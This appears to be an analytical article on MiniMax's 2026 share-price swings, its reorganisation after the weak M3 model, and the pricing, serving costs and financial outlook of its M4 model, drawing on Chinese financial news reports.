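| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | HK$165 issue price, HK$345 at the close | Listing in Hong Kong |
| 18 March | HK$1,330 at the peak | M2.7 launch |
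| 1 June | Fell 15.7% | M3 launch |
| 8 June | HK$508 at the close | End of M3's launch discount |
| 14 July | HK$268 | MiniMax sells 35.6 million new shares |
| 22 October | HK$160.7 at the close | First close below the issue price |
| 25 November | HK$87.4 at the close | Lowest close |
| 3 December | HK$132.6 at the close | M4 launch in the evening |
| 4 December | HK$155.4 at the close | First trading day after the launch |

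The first-day price comes from 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026). At the March peak, MiniMax was worth about HK$430 billion ($55 billion), roughly 700 times its 2025 revenue. That valuation depended on expectations of enormous growth, so even moderate disappointments could cause a steep fall.

Few shares could be traded at the time, which can also exaggerate price movements. 虎嗅网 estimated that about 5% of all shares were tradable. In July, early investors became free to sell about another 46% (陆 gives 48.9%), and many had bought their shares far below the market price.

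The decline had started well before M3. 虎嗅网 attributes it to fading enthusiasm for the agent program OpenClaw and a price cut by DeepSeek. 凤凰网 reported that Chinese rivals later released more cheap models and that OpenAI and Anthropic also lowered their prices. In *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, 蔡 (2026) also attributes the decline to MiniMax's growing losses and the shortage of computing power.

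Some of the pressure on MiniMax's share price affected the whole sector. 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) attributes the October fall to a global decline in technology shares and to MiniMax's long wait for a highly capable model. By then, shares in Zhipu, the other large Chinese model developer listed in Hong Kong, had fallen 85% from their peak, and MiniMax's had fallen 88%, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026). M3 hurt confidence in MiniMax, but a company with a more successful model would probably have lost much of its value too.

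The recovery also began before M4's launch. The shares rose about 27% from their low on 25 November to the close on 2 December, during a rebound in technology stocks. They gained another 19% on 3 December, presumably in anticipation of the launch that evening.

On 4 December, MiniMax's shares rose as much as 48% during the day, 财新网 reported, but closed only 17% higher. 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) identified M4's adaptation to Chinese chips as the feature that attracted the most attention. Even after these gains, the shares cost 6% less than at the listing and 88% less than at the peak.

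### One department for M3, the whole company for M4

Yan told the partner event on 6 December that M3 had turned out badly because MiniMax had lost sight of being a large-model company and had left language models to a single department. After M3, the company reorganised and spent five months on what he described as one aim, pushing intelligence further toward the frontier. 凤凰网 reported that he called this way of working "founder mode", a Silicon Valley term, but applied it to everyone in the company.

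佘 (2026), writing from outside the company, similarly argues in *MiniMax不是慕容复* that MiniMax had put too many resources into AI companions, speech and video. MiniMax had successes in those fields. At the event, Yan said that people had downloaded its open video model H3 200 million times in two months. But a model developer's reputation increasingly depended on coding and agent work, where MiniMax had fallen behind.

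Yan also said that the design of M4 had begun a year earlier, about six months before M3 came out, and that rebuilding the infrastructure had taken the whole year. MiniMax had started the project under its old structure, which complicates the story of a five-month turnaround. The reorganisation may still have helped the company finish M4 and train it well. 陆 notes that public information is too limited to reconstruct how MiniMax had previously divided its resources.

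An early start would also fit July reports of a model called "M3 Pro", with 2.7 trillion parameters, planned for the third quarter. M4 has 2.74 trillion, and MiniMax has released no other language model near that size. However, the company was still using the Pro name in October, when it launched M3.1 Flash and said that an "M3.1 Pro" would follow, according to a 界面新闻 report, *MiniMax正式更新M3.1 Flash版本* (2026). Six weeks later, it released M4 instead.

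M4 is therefore probably the planned Pro model under another name, or a later version of it. MiniMax has not confirmed this, and despite the similar size, the reported model may not yet have had M4's attention design or training. If they are the same project, M4 came out at least two months late.

### What MiniMax sells with M4

M4 gives MiniMax an expensive model to sell alongside the cheap M3.1 Flash. M4's new input and output cost about five times as much as Flash's, so a customer has reason to use Flash for routine work and save M4 for tasks on which Flash fails. The difference between $0.42 and $1.92 matters a great deal to a service that handles millions of simple requests, but hardly matters for a task that takes a programmer a day if M4 is more likely to finish it.

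Businesses that build M4 into their own products pay per token through the API, which MiniMax recommends for production use. The M Plan subscription is meant for individual developers. TrustList lists M4 as available through M Plan and paid MiniMax Code plans.

M Plan subscribers can use MiniMax Code without a separate subscription, or connect their plan to rival tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, so MiniMax can sell tokens to developers who prefer another company's program. Subscribers who use MiniMax Code also get extra features, such as more scheduled tasks and the ability to publish websites under their own domain names, which give them a reason to keep using it.

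Publishing M4's weights could attract customers that need more control. 每日经济新闻 describes how a financial company could train M4 further on its own rules, using tasks such as checking formulas and tracing figures to their sources. But such companies would not pay for tokens from MiniMax, so MiniMax's income from an open M4 will depend partly on the licence.

MiniMax can sustain M4's prices only if the model is cheap to run, which was a main purpose of its attention design and storage system. A fully used Huawei 950DT would earn roughly $17.70 an hour from output, at $3.10 per million tokens and the 1,589 tokens per second measured in MiniMax's own test. By comparison, renting an H800 for M1's reinforcement learning cost $2.07 an hour, although the 950DT's price may be quite different.

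This estimate suggests that M4 could be profitable through the API. It leaves out the income from input tokens and the cost of the separate chips that process them, and it assumes that customers keep the decode chips busy day and night. Subscribers who get their tokens at a large discount would bring in less.

### Whether growth can cover the losses

The optimistic case rests on growth and efficiency. Revenue almost quadrupled in a year, most of it now comes from a business that better models can directly expand, and M4 has put MiniMax back among the leading Chinese developers. In its results filing, MiniMax predicted that models would take on "sustained responsibility for complex, multi-step tasks". M4 is much better than M3 at such tasks, which use a lot of tokens.

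MiniMax would need higher margins as well as higher sales to cover its research costs. If it had $400 million in revenue in half a year, in line with the August figure, the first half's gross margin of 17.9% would leave about $72 million for research that cost $297 million. To cover that research, it would need half-year revenue of $1.66 billion at the same margin, more than four times the August rate, or $594 million at a 50% margin. M4's efficiency could therefore help the company's finances more than its benchmark scores could, provided that MiniMax keeps the savings.

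Price competition makes that difficult. According to Sacra, when one developer offers a strong model at a lower price, others have to charge less or give more away. Cheaper serving then benefits customers more than the company. MiniMax has also published the code for its storage system, so competitors can learn from it, although they would need models suited to it. An advantage can also disappear quickly. Twelve days after M3's launch, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook it, according to 虎嗅网. M4 may keep its position longer, but it is so new that no sales figures have been published.

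财新网 reported on 27 November that Apple had removed a MiniMax chat app from its store over "sexual content". MiniMax's consumer products brought in $42.6 million in the first half, but the filing does not break that down by app, so the cost of the removal is hard to estimate. The removal probably did little to cause the shares' November low, which came two days before the report. Several subsidiaries also face intellectual property lawsuits. As of the end of June, MiniMax had set aside no money for them because it could not predict the outcome.

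MiniMax has enough money for the near future. It had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June. In July, it raised another $1.2 billion by selling shares and about $820 million through convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares at HK$335 each or have repaid in 2027. The share price on 4 December was less than half that, and at that price investors would choose repayment. Without the bond money, MiniMax could cover losses at the first half's rate for about four years, but that rate had doubled within a year.
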